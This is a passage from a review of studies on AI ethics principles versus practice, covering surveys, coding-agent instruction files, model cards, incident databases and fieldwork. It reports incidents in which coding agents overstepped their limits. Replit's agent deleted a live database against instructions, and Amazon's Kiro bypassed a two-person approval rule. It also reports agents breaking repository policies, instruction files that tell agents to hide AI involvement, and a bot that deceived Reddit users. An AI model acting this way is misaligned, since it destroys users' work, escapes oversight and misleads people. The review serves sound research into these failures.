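| Pant and colleagues, 100 practitioners | Ticked the principles they knew, of eight | 1st | 6th | 5th |

Privacy ranks in the upper half of every row. Khan and colleagues suggest that people have recognised its importance as more AI systems have gone online. Laws may have helped too. In the 2024 survey, respondents in Europe were less familiar than North Americans with most principles, but not with data protection, the right to privacy or the EU's AI Act. Privacy also means much the same thing on every list, unlike the other two.

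Transparency's rank varies between surveys partly because they define it differently. Rothenberger and colleagues defined it as a system disclosing that it is an AI, while Jakesch and colleagues defined it as producing decisions that people can understand. The Australian principle covers both, and Khan and colleagues list explainability and interpretability as separate entries. Someone who wants chatbots to identify themselves but doesn't expect anyone to explain a neural network could rate transparency high in Rothenberger's survey and low in Jakesch's.

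Fairness ranks low in every practitioner sample except the American one. The 2019 survey worded it as "bias should be minimised", and the researchers suspected that some respondents didn't understand the word "bias". Khan and colleagues listed justice alongside fairness. The American practitioners read that a fair system "treats all people equally", which is hard to object to. They were also an unusually liberal group, and biased hiring and sentencing software had been in the news in their country for years. Six rows are too little evidence to choose among these explanations, and averaging the rows into a single ranking would be even less justified.

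All of these surveys were complete by early 2023. Later surveys mostly cover other questions. Baldwin and colleagues asked about familiarity, and *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025) describes an early 2024 survey that asked contributors to 85 machine-learning projects which principles they implement. The researchers had chosen those projects because they already showed signs of responsible AI, so the answers can't represent developers in general.

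### What respondents would give up

A rating shows what respondents say matters when they do not have to give up anything for it. Ratings can still be useful to a company, which would have good reason to expect trouble with its privacy policy if hardly anyone had agreed with privacy as a principle. But respondents who rate both privacy and fairness at 5 have not said which they would choose if they could have only one.

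The US study also asked respondents to choose between values that conflict. Majorities preferred privacy to both performance and fairness, and all three groups preferred safety to autonomy and to transparency. Practitioners had picked fairness more often than the public, but most still chose privacy over it. The US sample split almost evenly between fairness and performance, and the answer depended on the system. Across the groups, respondents favoured performance for diagnosing disease and recommending films, and fairness for loans and advertisements, so no single ranking of values could have predicted their answers.

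Researchers can also get past declared priorities by asking what a company has in place. For *The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 249 people at 211 software companies, 111 of them Finnish and 53 American. Only 106 of the companies developed AI, but the researchers pooled all the answers because the two kinds of company hardly differed. The questions covered the same principles as their 2019 interviews, so fairness was again missing.

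| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Plan for unexpected behaviour by the system | 48% had one |
| Problems caused by unexpected behaviour | 34% had experienced them |
| Misuse | 51% felt that nobody could misuse their system |
| Personal responsibility for harm | 49% of those who answered felt it; 16% skipped the question |
| Legal liability | 39% skipped the question or didn't know |
| Tracing decisions back to individuals | 43% said they could |
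| Documentation | 26% had little or none |

The 49% who felt personally responsible are about 41% of everyone surveyed, because that figure excludes people who skipped the question. The 48% are those whose company had a fallback plan, and the rest include people who didn't know whether theirs had one.

These answers also fit poorly with the ratings. Many respondents called transparency important, yet a quarter had little or no documentation of how their system was developed. Answers about practice are still self-reported, however, and Vakkuri and colleagues write that the open-ended answers made them doubt whether many of the companies that claimed to trace decisions actually did.

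Yamani and colleagues gave eight language models the three tasks from the US study and a fourth, ranking a list of software requirements. The models picked the same five values as the practitioners, but their rankings of the requirements didn't consistently match the values in their earlier answers. The models are old, and their inconsistency isn't evidence that engineers are inconsistent, but the fourth task would work just as well with people. An engineer deciding whether to build the bias test or the new payment page first is at least choosing between things that take time to build.

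A survey of trade-offs would also need to state how much each choice sacrifices. Jakesch and colleagues told respondents that equal treatment "may make the system's predictions less accurate", but did not say how much less. Someone who prefers fairness might accept one more wrong diagnosis in a thousand but refuse fifty.

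## Taxonomies built from developers' files and from recorded incidents

Researchers can also sort texts that people wrote for other purposes. Developers write instructions for AI coding agents and documentation for the models they publish, and journalists report on systems that fail in public. These texts were not written to please an interviewer. Anyone can also read the public files directly, whereas a survey can only record a company's claim that it documents its work.

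The drawback of using developers' files is that researchers can't ask follow-up questions the way Holstein and colleagues did with managers who at first recalled no fairness problems. A file that doesn't mention bias may come from a team that never considered it, one that tests for it every week, or one whose lawyers advised against putting anything in writing.

Developers' records can also be prompted, much like survey answers. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, gives developers a documentation template with a section for risks. A developer who writes two sentences about bias there is responding to that prompt.

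### Instructions for coding agents

AI coding agents write and change software with varying degrees of independence, and developers steer them through configuration files stored with the project's code. A developer might write that the agent must never delete data without asking. In *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents* (2026), Treude, Baltes and Cheong argued that developers were starting to put ethics into practice in such files, and that studying the files would reveal which values developers put first. They had looked at only 25 repositories, each of which holds one project's code and its history. All three then worked with Gao and colleagues on a study of 40,079 files, which the team collected from 8,893 public repositories in August 2026.

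Two language models classified each of the files' 229,816 sections by whether it matched any of Australia's eight AI ethics principles. A file counted as ethics-related if either model flagged at least one of its sections.

With the first version of the prompt, the models found only 35% of the relevant files by the weighted estimate, which is why their agreement with human coders fell so far after weighting. People had read 336 of the 2,681 files that both models flagged, but only 381 of the 35,607 that neither flagged. A relevant file that both models missed therefore counted for nearly twelve times as much in the weighted result as one that both found.

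With the final prompt, the models found 89% of the relevant files, and 85% of the files they flagged were relevant. They flagged 39.4% of all files, so the corrected share is 39.4% × 0.85 / 0.89, or about 38%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. With the first prompt, they had flagged only 13%. A team that skipped the weighting might have published that figure and concluded that developers seldom write such instructions.

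The flagged files came from 61.5% of the repositories. The team read 68 to 95 files closely for each principle. The table gives each principle's share of files and the most common kind of instruction among those the team read closely.

| Principle | Share of all files | Most common kind of instruction | Share of files read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% | Get a person's approval before acting | 60% |
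| Transparency and explainability | 16.0% | Explain actions, decisions and consequences | 60% |
| Privacy protection and security | 15.1% | Keep passwords and other sensitive data from leaking | 62% |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% | Avoid damage while working | 38% |
| Fairness | 5.6% | Support other languages and regions | 42% |
| Contestability | 1.2% | Leave the agent's decisions open to objection | 54% |
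| Human-centred values | 1.2% | Keep people the authors of their own work | 45% |
| Wellbeing | 0.6% | Spare the project's community extra work | 37% |

The principles change meaning when developers turn them into instructions. In the files, accountability mostly means that the agent must get approval before acting, not that someone is responsible for the outcome. Of the 95 files the team read for this principle, 57 required approval before the agent acted, and only 15 required anyone to review the result. A developer who approves forty changes in an afternoon has followed the rule but may be unable to explain any of them afterwards.

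Fairness has moved even further from its original meaning. It mostly means translating an interface or making it work for people with disabilities. None of the 93 files the team read for fairness dealt with bias or unfair discrimination. This may be a less serious failing than it seems, because most of these projects are presumably ordinary software. An agent that builds a website is more likely to leave out an image description than to make a decision about a person, such as whether to grant a loan. Still, the 5.6% doesn't measure how much developers care about bias.

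Transparency in these files mostly means reporting honestly to the developer. For example, one file includes an instruction not to call output "working or verified" when it has only been compiled. Only 15 of the 95 transparency files deal with whether other people can tell that AI did the work, and six of those contain instructions to remove the traces. The transparency category therefore includes instructions to hide the use of AI as well as instructions to disclose it.

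These rules mainly protect the people closest to the agent. Gao and colleagues found that 57% of the sampled files name developers, maintainers or other members of the project's community, while 20% name end users or society. Even the rules under wellbeing, the principle that covers society and the environment, are often about volunteers' workload. One project limits agents to ten proposed changes a day per operator so that human reviewers can keep up. The real difference is probably smaller than these percentages suggest, because the team counted only people whom a file explicitly mentions, and a rule about securing a login page may not be counted as protecting anyone. The sample also covers only public projects, and a bank's private files might mention customers and regulators far more often.

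The researchers acknowledge that some of these instructions may also have no ethical motive. One settings file blocks a command that discards changes because such commands "have caused work loss multiple times". This instruction fits reliability and safety, but the developer may only have wanted to stop losing work. Someone would have to ask these developers to find out how many had ethics in mind.

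### Whether agents follow the instructions

Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents follow the instructions in the files. A month later, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, tested this for instructions of every kind. They matched 621 versions of these files with 6,541 sets of changes that agents had made in 268 repositories. A language model wrote a small checking script for each instruction, and the researchers kept a script only if it passed its tests and at least one independently written script supported it. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others almost never.

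In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark built from the written policies of 12 repositories, leading agents violated 43.1% of the policies that applied. Nearly half of the violations happened while the agent was working. This suggests that agents may also violate ethical instructions, since the most common one, to ask first, is about how the agent works. Checking the finished code can show whether an image has a description, but not whether the agent waited for permission.

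*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) collected 455 rules from 102 software communities about when an agent must refuse, disclose its involvement, verify its work or hand over to a person. Some of these rules had to be left out of the test because the communities had published them only in places the agent couldn't reach, such as a project website.

None of these results measures how often agents follow ethical instructions specifically, and the 39.4% clearly does not measure the share of files that make an agent behave more ethically.

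### Warnings in model documentation

Developers who publish a model usually describe it in a model card, which covers what the model is for and where it fails. For *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024), Gao, Zahedi and colleagues collected 2,347 model cards and similar files from Hugging Face and the code-sharing platform GitHub. (The paper's conclusion gives 2,346, but the parts add up to 2,347.) They searched these files for words related to ethics, removed false matches such as "bias" in its statistical sense, and kept only one copy of near-identical texts, which left 265 documents.

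The researchers derived 81 codes from these documents and grouped them into six themes. About half of the documents described risks in the model's behaviour, such as biased or false output, and about half restricted its use, for instance by ruling out critical decisions about people. Ways of reducing risk appeared in 43%, references to other material in 32% and problems with the training data in 28%. The sixth theme was mixed and included disclaimers and energy use. The researchers took some inspiration for the grouping from a standard model card template, and many of the developers had presumably filled in a similar one, so the themes partly reflect its headings.

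The documents name problems but offer little help in solving them. Among those that described behavioural risks, 75% mentioned them only briefly, 19% gave examples and 6% reported measurements. Advice for developers who want to use the model appeared in 28% of the documents, and only about a third of that advice was concrete enough to act on, which works out to roughly 26 of the 265 documents. One of these described a filter for the model's input and output. More typically, a document recommended safety testing suited to the developer's application without explaining how to do it.

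Coverage is worse across the whole platform, because the 265 documents were the ones with relevant content. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined all 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks, down from 17% in 2022, and in most of those the developer had not filled in the details the template asks for. That left 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, that described any risk.

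Many of these model cards had copied their warnings from another card. Developers who adapt an existing model often keep its documentation, so a warning about gender bias may appear in a thousand cards without any of the later developers having thought about it. Counting these cards then measures how popular the original model was.

### Cases from the AI Incident Database

A third kind of taxonomy is built from incidents of harm. Wei and Zhou (2022), in *AI Ethics Issues in Real World*, chose 150 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that relies mostly on news reports. The cases date from 2010 to 2021. Two coders derived eight kinds of issue from the material.

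| Kind of issue | Incidents, of 150 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate use (bad performance) | 48 | Robots that slowed down production at Tesla |
| Racial discrimination | 38 | A passport checker that rejected an Asian man's photo because his eyes were "closed" |
| Physical safety | 32 | Crashes of self-driving cars |
| Unfair algorithm (evaluation) | 22 | Scoring software that rated teachers unsatisfactory |
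| Gender discrimination | 19 | Recruitment software that passed fewer women |
| Privacy | 12 | Monitoring of students during remote exams |
| Unethical (illegal) use | 11 | Fake videos of Barack Obama |
| Mental health | 4 | A bot that deceived people on Reddit |

The coders agreed closely, but the categories overlap because some name a harm and others name a cause or a kind of user. The largest category has little to do with ethics. For example, a robot that slows down a car factory is mainly a problem for the factory's owner.

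Wei and Zhou conclude that their findings are consistent with the principles that Jobin and colleagues found in guidelines, partly because physical safety ranks third among their issues and non-maleficence ranks third among the principles. The matching ranks are probably a coincidence, as the two lists divide the subject differently. Transparency, the most frequent principle, has no category of its own in Wei and Zhou's list. They argue that a lack of transparency caused many of the failures, which may be true but is hard to establish from a news story.

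Later taxonomies mostly record these things separately. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) has separate codebooks for the harm, the failure that led to it and the people affected. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) labels 487 events involving AI agents by causal role, mechanism and outcome, among other things. Only 81 of the 336 events in which a generative system acted as an agent led to actual harm, so a collection limited to actual harm would have missed about three quarters of them. There is still no standard scheme. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, but nobody has applied any of them to all its incidents.

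### When the agent doesn't stop

The newest of these taxonomies, from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, is directly relevant to the instructions that developers write. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 695 incidents from two public databases, counting chatbots as agents with little autonomy. They formed 12 categories based on what went wrong between the system and the people who used or encountered it, and an incident could fall into several.

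| When it went wrong | What happened (number of incidents) |
|---|---|
| During the task | The agent exceeded the request (261); people couldn't tell where information came from (224) or what they were dealing with (88); they had too little control (81) or couldn't see what the agent was doing (38) |
| After an error | Nobody noticed it in time (152); there was no time to intervene (60); an attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed (42); nobody could repair the damage (42) |
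| Over a longer period | The agent's behaviour drifted (56); users became dependent on it (54); permissions outlived their purpose (44) |

A taxonomy of this kind can reveal a different problem in a familiar case. Wei and Zhou's scheme lists what appears to be the same Reddit bot under mental health, while this one lists it under unclear roles because people on the site took it for a human.

Developers' accountability rules depend on an approval step, which failed in several of the incidents. The coding agent of Replit, a programming platform, deleted a live database even though the company founder using the agent had told it to change nothing. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, inherited an engineer's access rights and so bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes. The resulting outage lasted about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues add that an approval step may be missing for the one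 operation that matters, or people may come to approve everything without looking.

They see a prohibition in a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against others. Developers can instead block an action through permission settings or hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points. Yet in the October study by Gao and colleagues, hooks, settings and a related kind of configuration file made up only 1.4% of the ethics-related files. The true share may be higher, because code that blocks a command may contain no words that a language model would classify as ethics.

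The incident counts are much less reliable than the categories. Wang and colleagues checked a random 280 of the records that their search had passed over and found 23 relevant ones, all of which fitted the existing categories. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the relevant ones in the two databases.

### How a harm gets into a database

The databases record only some of the harms AI causes. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four filters that an incident must pass to be included: someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause and report it, and the database must then pick up the report. Differences in the chance of passing each filter compound. If a shocking chatbot reply has a 90% chance of passing each one and a gradual harm has a 50% chance, the first reaches the database 66% of the time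 (0.9⁴) and the second 6% (0.5⁴). If the two were equally common, the database would contain about ten times as many shocking replies as gradual harms.

Growing dependence on a chatbot is a gradual harm of this sort. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event that anyone could report. The presence of only four mental health cases among Wei and Zhou's 150 is therefore poor evidence that such harm is rare. The cases also predate the wide use of chatbots as companions.

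Incident databases also over-represent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' own risk disclosures. These taxonomies seldom draw on complaints that users write themselves.

### What developers raise and what goes wrong

Haoyu Gao, who led both studies of developers' files, also led the most direct comparison of practitioners' concerns with recorded incidents. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 developers who build software on ready-made models, and drew eight concerns from the transcripts. They asked 86 other practitioners to rate the importance of addressing each one, then sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database into the same eight categories.

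| Concern | Interviewees who raised it, of 16 | Mean rating, from 1 to 5 | Incidents, of 874 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data used to adapt the model | 7 | 4.56 | 66 |
| Leaks of private data by the model | 8 | 4.55 | 18 |
| Data used to train the original model | 5 | 4.52 | 4 |
| Storage and handling of data | 4 | 4.35 | 27 |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 242 |
| Reliability | 8 | 4.27 | 440 |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 283 |
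| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 270 |

The three concerns with the lowest ratings are the three most common in the incidents. The ratings are all high and close together, though, so they are weak evidence that developers worry about the wrong things. Much of the mismatch also arises because stories about incidents describe symptoms of problems that developers try to fix at the cause. A story about a racist chatbot, for example, describes what the chatbot wrote and seldom the data behind it, but a developer who cleans that data is trying to prevent the same harm. The products also differ, with about 20% of the incidents involving safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, compared with two of the 16 interviewees' projects.

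The gap is harder to explain away for malicious use, which only five interviewees raised but which figured in 28% of the incidents. Rao and colleagues found a similar gap, with malicious use making up 4% of the risks that developers mentioned in model cards but 22% of recorded incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents. Both teams took their incidents from the same database in the same month, so only their findings about developers corroborate each other.

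Developers do consider malicious use important when asked about it. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, 87% of respondents called it very or extremely important. Apparently it isn't what comes to mind first, which would fit the tendency of interviewees in several earlier studies to leave responsibility with the user. The 2024 study of documentation also found warnings about misuse in 21% of its documents. This is compatible with Rao and colleagues' 4%, because the 21% is a share of documents and the 4% is a share of all the risks mentioned. If a card lists ten risks and one is misuse, it counts as a full document in the first figure, but only one of its ten mentions counts as misuse in the second.

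| Concern | When researchers ask | Model documentation | Agents' instructions | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Common in interviews, but low in most rankings | Biased output in 36% of documents | In none of the 93 fairness files | Racial in 25% and gender in 13% of Wei and Zhou's cases |
| Privacy | In the upper half of every ranking | Privacy and security are 3% of risk mentions | Privacy and security in 15% of files | 8% of Wei and Zhou's cases |
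| Malicious use | Raised by 5 of 16 developers | 21% of documents, 4% of risk mentions | A few of the wellbeing files | 28% of 874 cases |
| Lack of time, money or support | In about three quarters of 161 studies | No theme | No category | No category |

Privacy means different things in different sources. Practitioners rank it high, and it appears often in agents' instructions, but in those instructions it mostly means keeping the project's own passwords and keys secret. Wei and Zhou's privacy cases are mostly about organisations that exploit other people's data.

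The files cover some subjects that hardly appear in the older interviews, such as whether an agent discloses that its work is unfinished or sends volunteers more proposals than they can handle. Few interviewers could have heard about these before coding agents were widely used.

The last row of the table has a simpler explanation. Tight deadlines and indifferent managers are among the most common complaints in interviews, but developers have no reason to describe them to a coding agent and good reason to keep them out of a published model card. The closest thing to an admission of these problems may be the phrase "More information needed", or similar wording, which the 2024 study found under the ethics headings of 21 model cards.

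## Fieldwork, repeated interviews and experiments

Developers' files and incident reports show the results of decisions, but seldom who made them, what the alternatives were or whether anyone objected. Researchers can compare what practitioners say about ethics with what they do by watching them at work, interviewing the same people again some years later, or changing one condition and measuring whether decisions change. The count of methods by Deng and colleagues showed that few researchers have tried this.

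### Six months in a data science team

Samir Passi, a researcher at Cornell University, worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company from June to November 2017. The staff knew that Passi was also studying them. Passi led two projects, took part in several others, held more than 50 interviews and wrote more than 400 pages of notes. Two papers draw on this fieldwork. *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) describes how staff decided whether to trust a model, and *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how they decided what a model should predict. The papers use different pseudonyms, but the dates, counts and several quotations match. Both almost certainly describe the same team, so a reviewer should count them as evidence from one company.

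One project appears in both papers. A subsidiary collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its managers asked the data scientists to improve the quality of the leads, and the question the data scientists were trying to answer changed several times as they worked.

| What the team tried to find out | Why it didn't stop there |
|---|---|
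| Which leads are good? | Staff disagreed about what made a lead good |
| Which people could get a loan? | Dealers had different rules for approving loans |
| Which dealer would lend to this person? | Few dealers shared their decisions with the company |
| Is this person's credit score above 500? | Nobody could build an accurate enough model, and the project stopped |

The threshold of 500 came from market research and word of mouth in the business. The company had credit scores for only about a tenth of its leads, so the data scientists tried to predict which of the others had scores above 500.

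The seemingly technical change from the third question to the fourth affected who might get a loan. Under the third, each person's details would go to the dealer most likely to lend to them. Under the fourth, people with scores below 500 might never reach a dealer, even if some dealers had lent to people like them. That seems worse for applicants, but Passi and Barocas point out that matching people to dealers would also have reproduced any bias in the dealers' past decisions. A fixed threshold might have led dealers to consider people they usually passed over. Which version is fairer depends on whether one cares more about each person's chances or about correcting old biases. The staff never explicitly debated this, and chose based on what data they had and what more data would cost.

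The project also raised a privacy question, which Passi and Barocas mention only as a practical obstacle. American law barred the company from getting people's exact credit scores from credit bureaus without their consent, so the team was trying to predict information about people that it could not lawfully look up.

An interviewer who arrived in November, after the project had stopped, would probably have missed most of this. A business analyst told Passi that month that the project had failed because people have bad credit for thousands of different reasons, many of which no data set records. This explains why the fourth question was hard to answer, but not how the team came to ask it. The interviewer might never have learned that the team had once posed the problem differently.

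*The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that developers often don't realise how many ethical decisions they make. If so, asking them to describe those decisions will produce an incomplete list, even if they answer honestly.

### Numbers that staff learned to live with

Passi and Jackson describe how the data scientist on the loan project tried to predict the scores. Many of the known scores came as ranges, and a large group fell in the range from 476 to 525, which included scores on both sides of the threshold of 500. Every attempt to deal with this group made the model less accurate, so the data scientist removed everyone in it from the data. Of the people the model then placed above 500, 76% actually had scores above 500.

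The data scientist acknowledged that this solution was imperfect. It removed the applicants for whom a correct answer mattered most, and it made the model look better than it would have been in use, because new applicants near the threshold would have kept arriving. If a third of the people whom the model placed above 500 had come from the deleted range, and half of those placements had been wrong, the 76% would have fallen to about 67%. An interviewer who asked about accuracy could have been told 76%, which was correct, without learning any of this.

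The team's other main project in the paper was a model to predict which business customers would cancel a service. Only about 30% of the customers it flagged went on to cancel, which disappointed the director of data science. The team then replaced the model's yes-or-no labels with a list of customers ranked by risk. "By doing this we deemphasize the 30%," the director said. A ranked list may well be more useful to someone deciding whom to call first. But it also draws attention away from how often the model is wrong, which a researcher sorting the material by ethical principle could reasonably classify as a transparency issue.

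Observation also revealed a difference between what one person did and what they later said. In June, two business analysts called the results useful within minutes of seeing them. The model's performance came up once in the hour-long meeting. The analysts were persuaded by a list of the factors that the model weighted most heavily, which matched what they already believed about their customers. In an October interview, one of the two said that the low accuracy had "shattered" expectations. Both reactions may have been sincere, but a researcher who had only the interview would conclude that this analyst judged models by their accuracy.

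When one of the analysts asked why an expected factor was missing from the top of the list, the project manager replied that the business might already be dealing with it, so that it no longer predicted cancellations. This may have been true. But if a match confirms a model and a mismatch counts as a discovery, it is hard to see what result would have counted against it. (In another project, staff rejected a model that matched their expectations completely, because it told them nothing new.)

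The fieldwork shows people acting in line with ethical principles as well as neglecting them. The data scientist on the loan project thought understanding how the model reached its decisions was "not that important". The business staff disagreed and refused even a pilot test without an explanation. They insisted on explainability, apparently for commercial reasons and without calling it a principle. Similarly, the six developers in Finland kept documentation but said their practices took no account of ethics.

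### What the observer changes

A researcher who joins a team also affects it. Business staff saw Passi as one of the data scientists and hesitated to criticise the team's work, saying things like "your team did its best". Passi had to remind them that this was a research interview. The researchers also found that staff recorded their code but not their choices about data, so they persuaded the company to start documenting its decisions in more detail. This probably helped the company, but anyone who later studied its documentation would have been partly studying the researchers' own work.

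The company could also decide what data Passi collected, but it had no say in the analysis. A company with something to hide would presumably not have hired a researcher.

Showing that nobody debated the ethics is also harder than showing that somebody deleted a group of applicants. Passi could record the deletion directly, but people might have discussed fairness over lunch or in a meeting of senior managers.

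The fieldwork dates from 2017, before most of the published lists of AI ethics principles existed, and neither paper mentions that the company had adopted any. It therefore shows people making ethically important choices without discussing them as such. This differs slightly from a gap between principles and practice, which can exist only if someone has endorsed the principles. Deng and colleagues contrast the loan project with more recent teams that look for bias while defining the problem, but much of that contrast probably rests on what those teams said about themselves.

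### Returning to the same people

Comparing different groups of people in different years can suggest a change when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 80% of practitioners at large companies call fairness important, against 40% at small ones. If a quarter of a survey's respondents work at large companies, 50% of all respondents will call fairness important. If three quarters of a later survey's respondents work at large companies, the figure will be 70%, a 20-point rise caused entirely by recruitment. Researchers who return to the same people avoid this problem because they can compare each person's answers with their earlier ones.

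Vaast (2025), in *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, comes closest to this design. Vaast studied how AI developers cope when there are reasonable arguments for opposite courses of action, and held 55 interviews in 2020 and 43 in 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, the second round returned to the same 26 practitioners as the first. Those practitioners perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue, however much or little they had worked on responsible AI themselves. (The numbers are compatible if 26 people took part in both rounds and others in only one, or if some people gave several interviews.)

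This is a perceived change, since someone who says in 2023 that ethics matters more than it used to is relying on memory. The same is true of practitioners who described their own growing awareness in several other recent studies. In Vaast's study, though, a researcher can use the 2020 interviews to check whether the same person talked about ethics differently then.

Even so, the design can't show what caused a change. The participants were three years further into their careers in 2023, and some had presumably become managers who have to think about ethics. The first interview may also have made them more attentive to it. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds, when many people outside the industry began to worry about AI. A shift in how people regard ethics also doesn't show that they build systems differently.

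Deng and colleagues also cite the survey comparison on fairness mentioned earlier, in which Oldfield (2023), in *Technical challenges and perception*, repeated the questions Holstein and colleagues had asked 267 practitioners. A larger share of Oldfield's respondents considered fairness important, and Oldfield took this as a sign of a general move towards that view.

Only 21 people answered the new survey, although Oldfield advertised it to more than 2,000 people and approached over 100 directly. If both samples had been random, the 95% margin of error for a share near 50% would be about 21 percentage points for the new survey and 6 for the old one, and a difference between the two surveys would have to exceed about 22 points to be unlikely to arise by chance. Neither sample was random, and Oldfield ran no statistical tests. Some practitioners told Oldfield that their employers might not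 like them answering, so those who did answer may have worked for companies with less to fear from questions about fairness.

This comparison is therefore much weaker evidence of change than Vaast's interviews. The questions were the same both times, so different wording can't explain a change in the answers, but the change could still come from different people answering.

People answered Oldfield's survey no later than September 2022, when the journal received the manuscript. Deng and colleagues date it to 2024, when it appeared in a journal issue, and contrast it with studies published between 2019 and 2022 in which many developers lacked awareness, even though its answers come from the same period. Reviewers who want to trace change over time should sort studies by when people answered, which can be two or three years before publication.

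Oldfield's own conclusion from the survey was much gloomier than Deng and colleagues' use of it suggests. Oldfield found that many of the problems from 2019 remained, and that new laws and guidance had left practitioners overwhelmed and undecided about which to follow. Some seemed to think it cheaper to skip proper checks and pay for public relations if something went wrong. *The gap between AI practitioners and ethics is widening* (Oldfield, 2023), an article for the London School of Economics, states this pessimistic view explicitly. Part of the remedy it proposes is a training and accreditation scheme from the Institute for Science and Technology, whose newsletter had carried the survey.

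The optimistic and pessimistic readings are compatible. If more practitioners come to believe in fairness while their work stays the same or improves more slowly than their attitudes, the gap between principles and practice widens even though no product has become less fair.

### A code of ethics and eleven scenarios

An experiment can show whether principles cause people to decide differently, which observation and repeated interviews cannot. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this for the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body that describes its code as a basis for ethical decisions. The study covers software development in general, not AI specifically.

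The team first tried interviews, but in two small pilot rounds, software researchers had trouble recalling ethical decisions they had made at work or seemed uncomfortable discussing them face to face. The team then turned to questions that developers had posted on an online forum, sorted 82 posts into six groups, and wrote short scenarios based on them. It added others from an older study of business students and kept 11 in all, on subjects such as collecting user data, reporting wrongdoing and being honest with customers.

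The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, and told the rest that it rested on the ACM code. The second group also saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. For each scenario, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

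McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any scenario, among either students or professionals. They had expected that some students might not read the code, so they repeated the analysis with only those who had opened it or spent at least 30 seconds on the page, and got the same result.

The counts for two of the scenarios show how small the differences were.

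| Participants who would… | Students, code | Students, no code | Professionals, code | Professionals, no code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write software that evades an official test | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| Copy work data to a personal drive to continue at home | 0 of 29 | 1 of 34 (3%) | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |

(The paper doesn't label the options in the first scenario, but the counts settle which is which. None of the 19 students who recalled a similar scandal agreed to write the software, which leaves 44 who might have. The other option attracted 47.)

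Of the 105 professionals in the table, 100 said that ethical behaviour is definitely or probably important for success in an organisation, yet 42 would write the test-evading software. At least 37 people therefore gave both answers in the same questionnaire, which the researchers don't discuss. This is perhaps the most direct evidence in these studies of a gap between principles and decisions, although the decision was imaginary and calling ethical behaviour "important for success" endorses it mainly on business grounds.

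### How much the null result shows

With 11 scenarios and the usual 5% threshold, there would be a 43% chance of at least one false positive if the tests were independent and the code had no effect (1 − 0.95¹¹). McNamara and colleagues therefore used a correction that requires stronger evidence when there are many tests. The largest difference among professionals was in a scenario about intellectual property, where 71% of those who saw the code chose one of the actions, compared with 50% of the others. By a simple comparison of those shares, chance alone would produce a gap that large with a probability of about 0.025. If that is the smallest of the 11 probabilities and the others are unremarkable, it would have to be below about 0.0045 to pass the correction. The students showed almost no difference in the same scenario (45% and 47%), so chance is a reasonable explanation for the professionals'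 gap.

But the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Suppose the code persuades one professional in ten to act differently in a scenario where opinion is otherwise evenly divided. A company would probably welcome that change, but a study with groups of 49 and 56 would detect it only about one time in six, even before the correction. The researchers acknowledge that a larger sample might have produced significant results.

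The comparison is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. The control group had read that the company had strong ethical standards, so both groups knew that their employer cared about ethics. The experiment therefore tested whether the text of the code adds anything to such a general statement, and did not compare a company that talks about ethics with one that doesn't.

Critics may also object that participants saw the code only briefly and that nothing depended on their choices. A real code can work more slowly, for instance by giving an employee grounds to refuse a manager's request, and a questionnaire can't reproduce that. But refusing to write dishonest software carries no risk in a questionnaire, while at work it might lose someone a promotion. If reading the code has no noticeable influence on people who risk nothing by doing the right thing, it seems unlikely to influence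 people who do risk something. This reply is persuasive for a code posted on a website, but much less so for training or for a code that a company enforces.

McNamara and colleagues cite several studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code of ethics, and others that found no effect.

The only significant result came from a non-randomised comparison. Nineteen students mentioned Dieselgate, the scandal over Volkswagen cars whose software reduced emissions only during official tests. None of the 19 would write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students (p = .013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known cases may influence developers more than codes do. That is plausible, but students who follow such news may already have been more careful. The researchers asked about news stories only after the scenarios, so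 it is unclear how many students had the scandal in mind when they answered. An experiment that showed the story to a random half of the participants could settle whether it affects their decisions.

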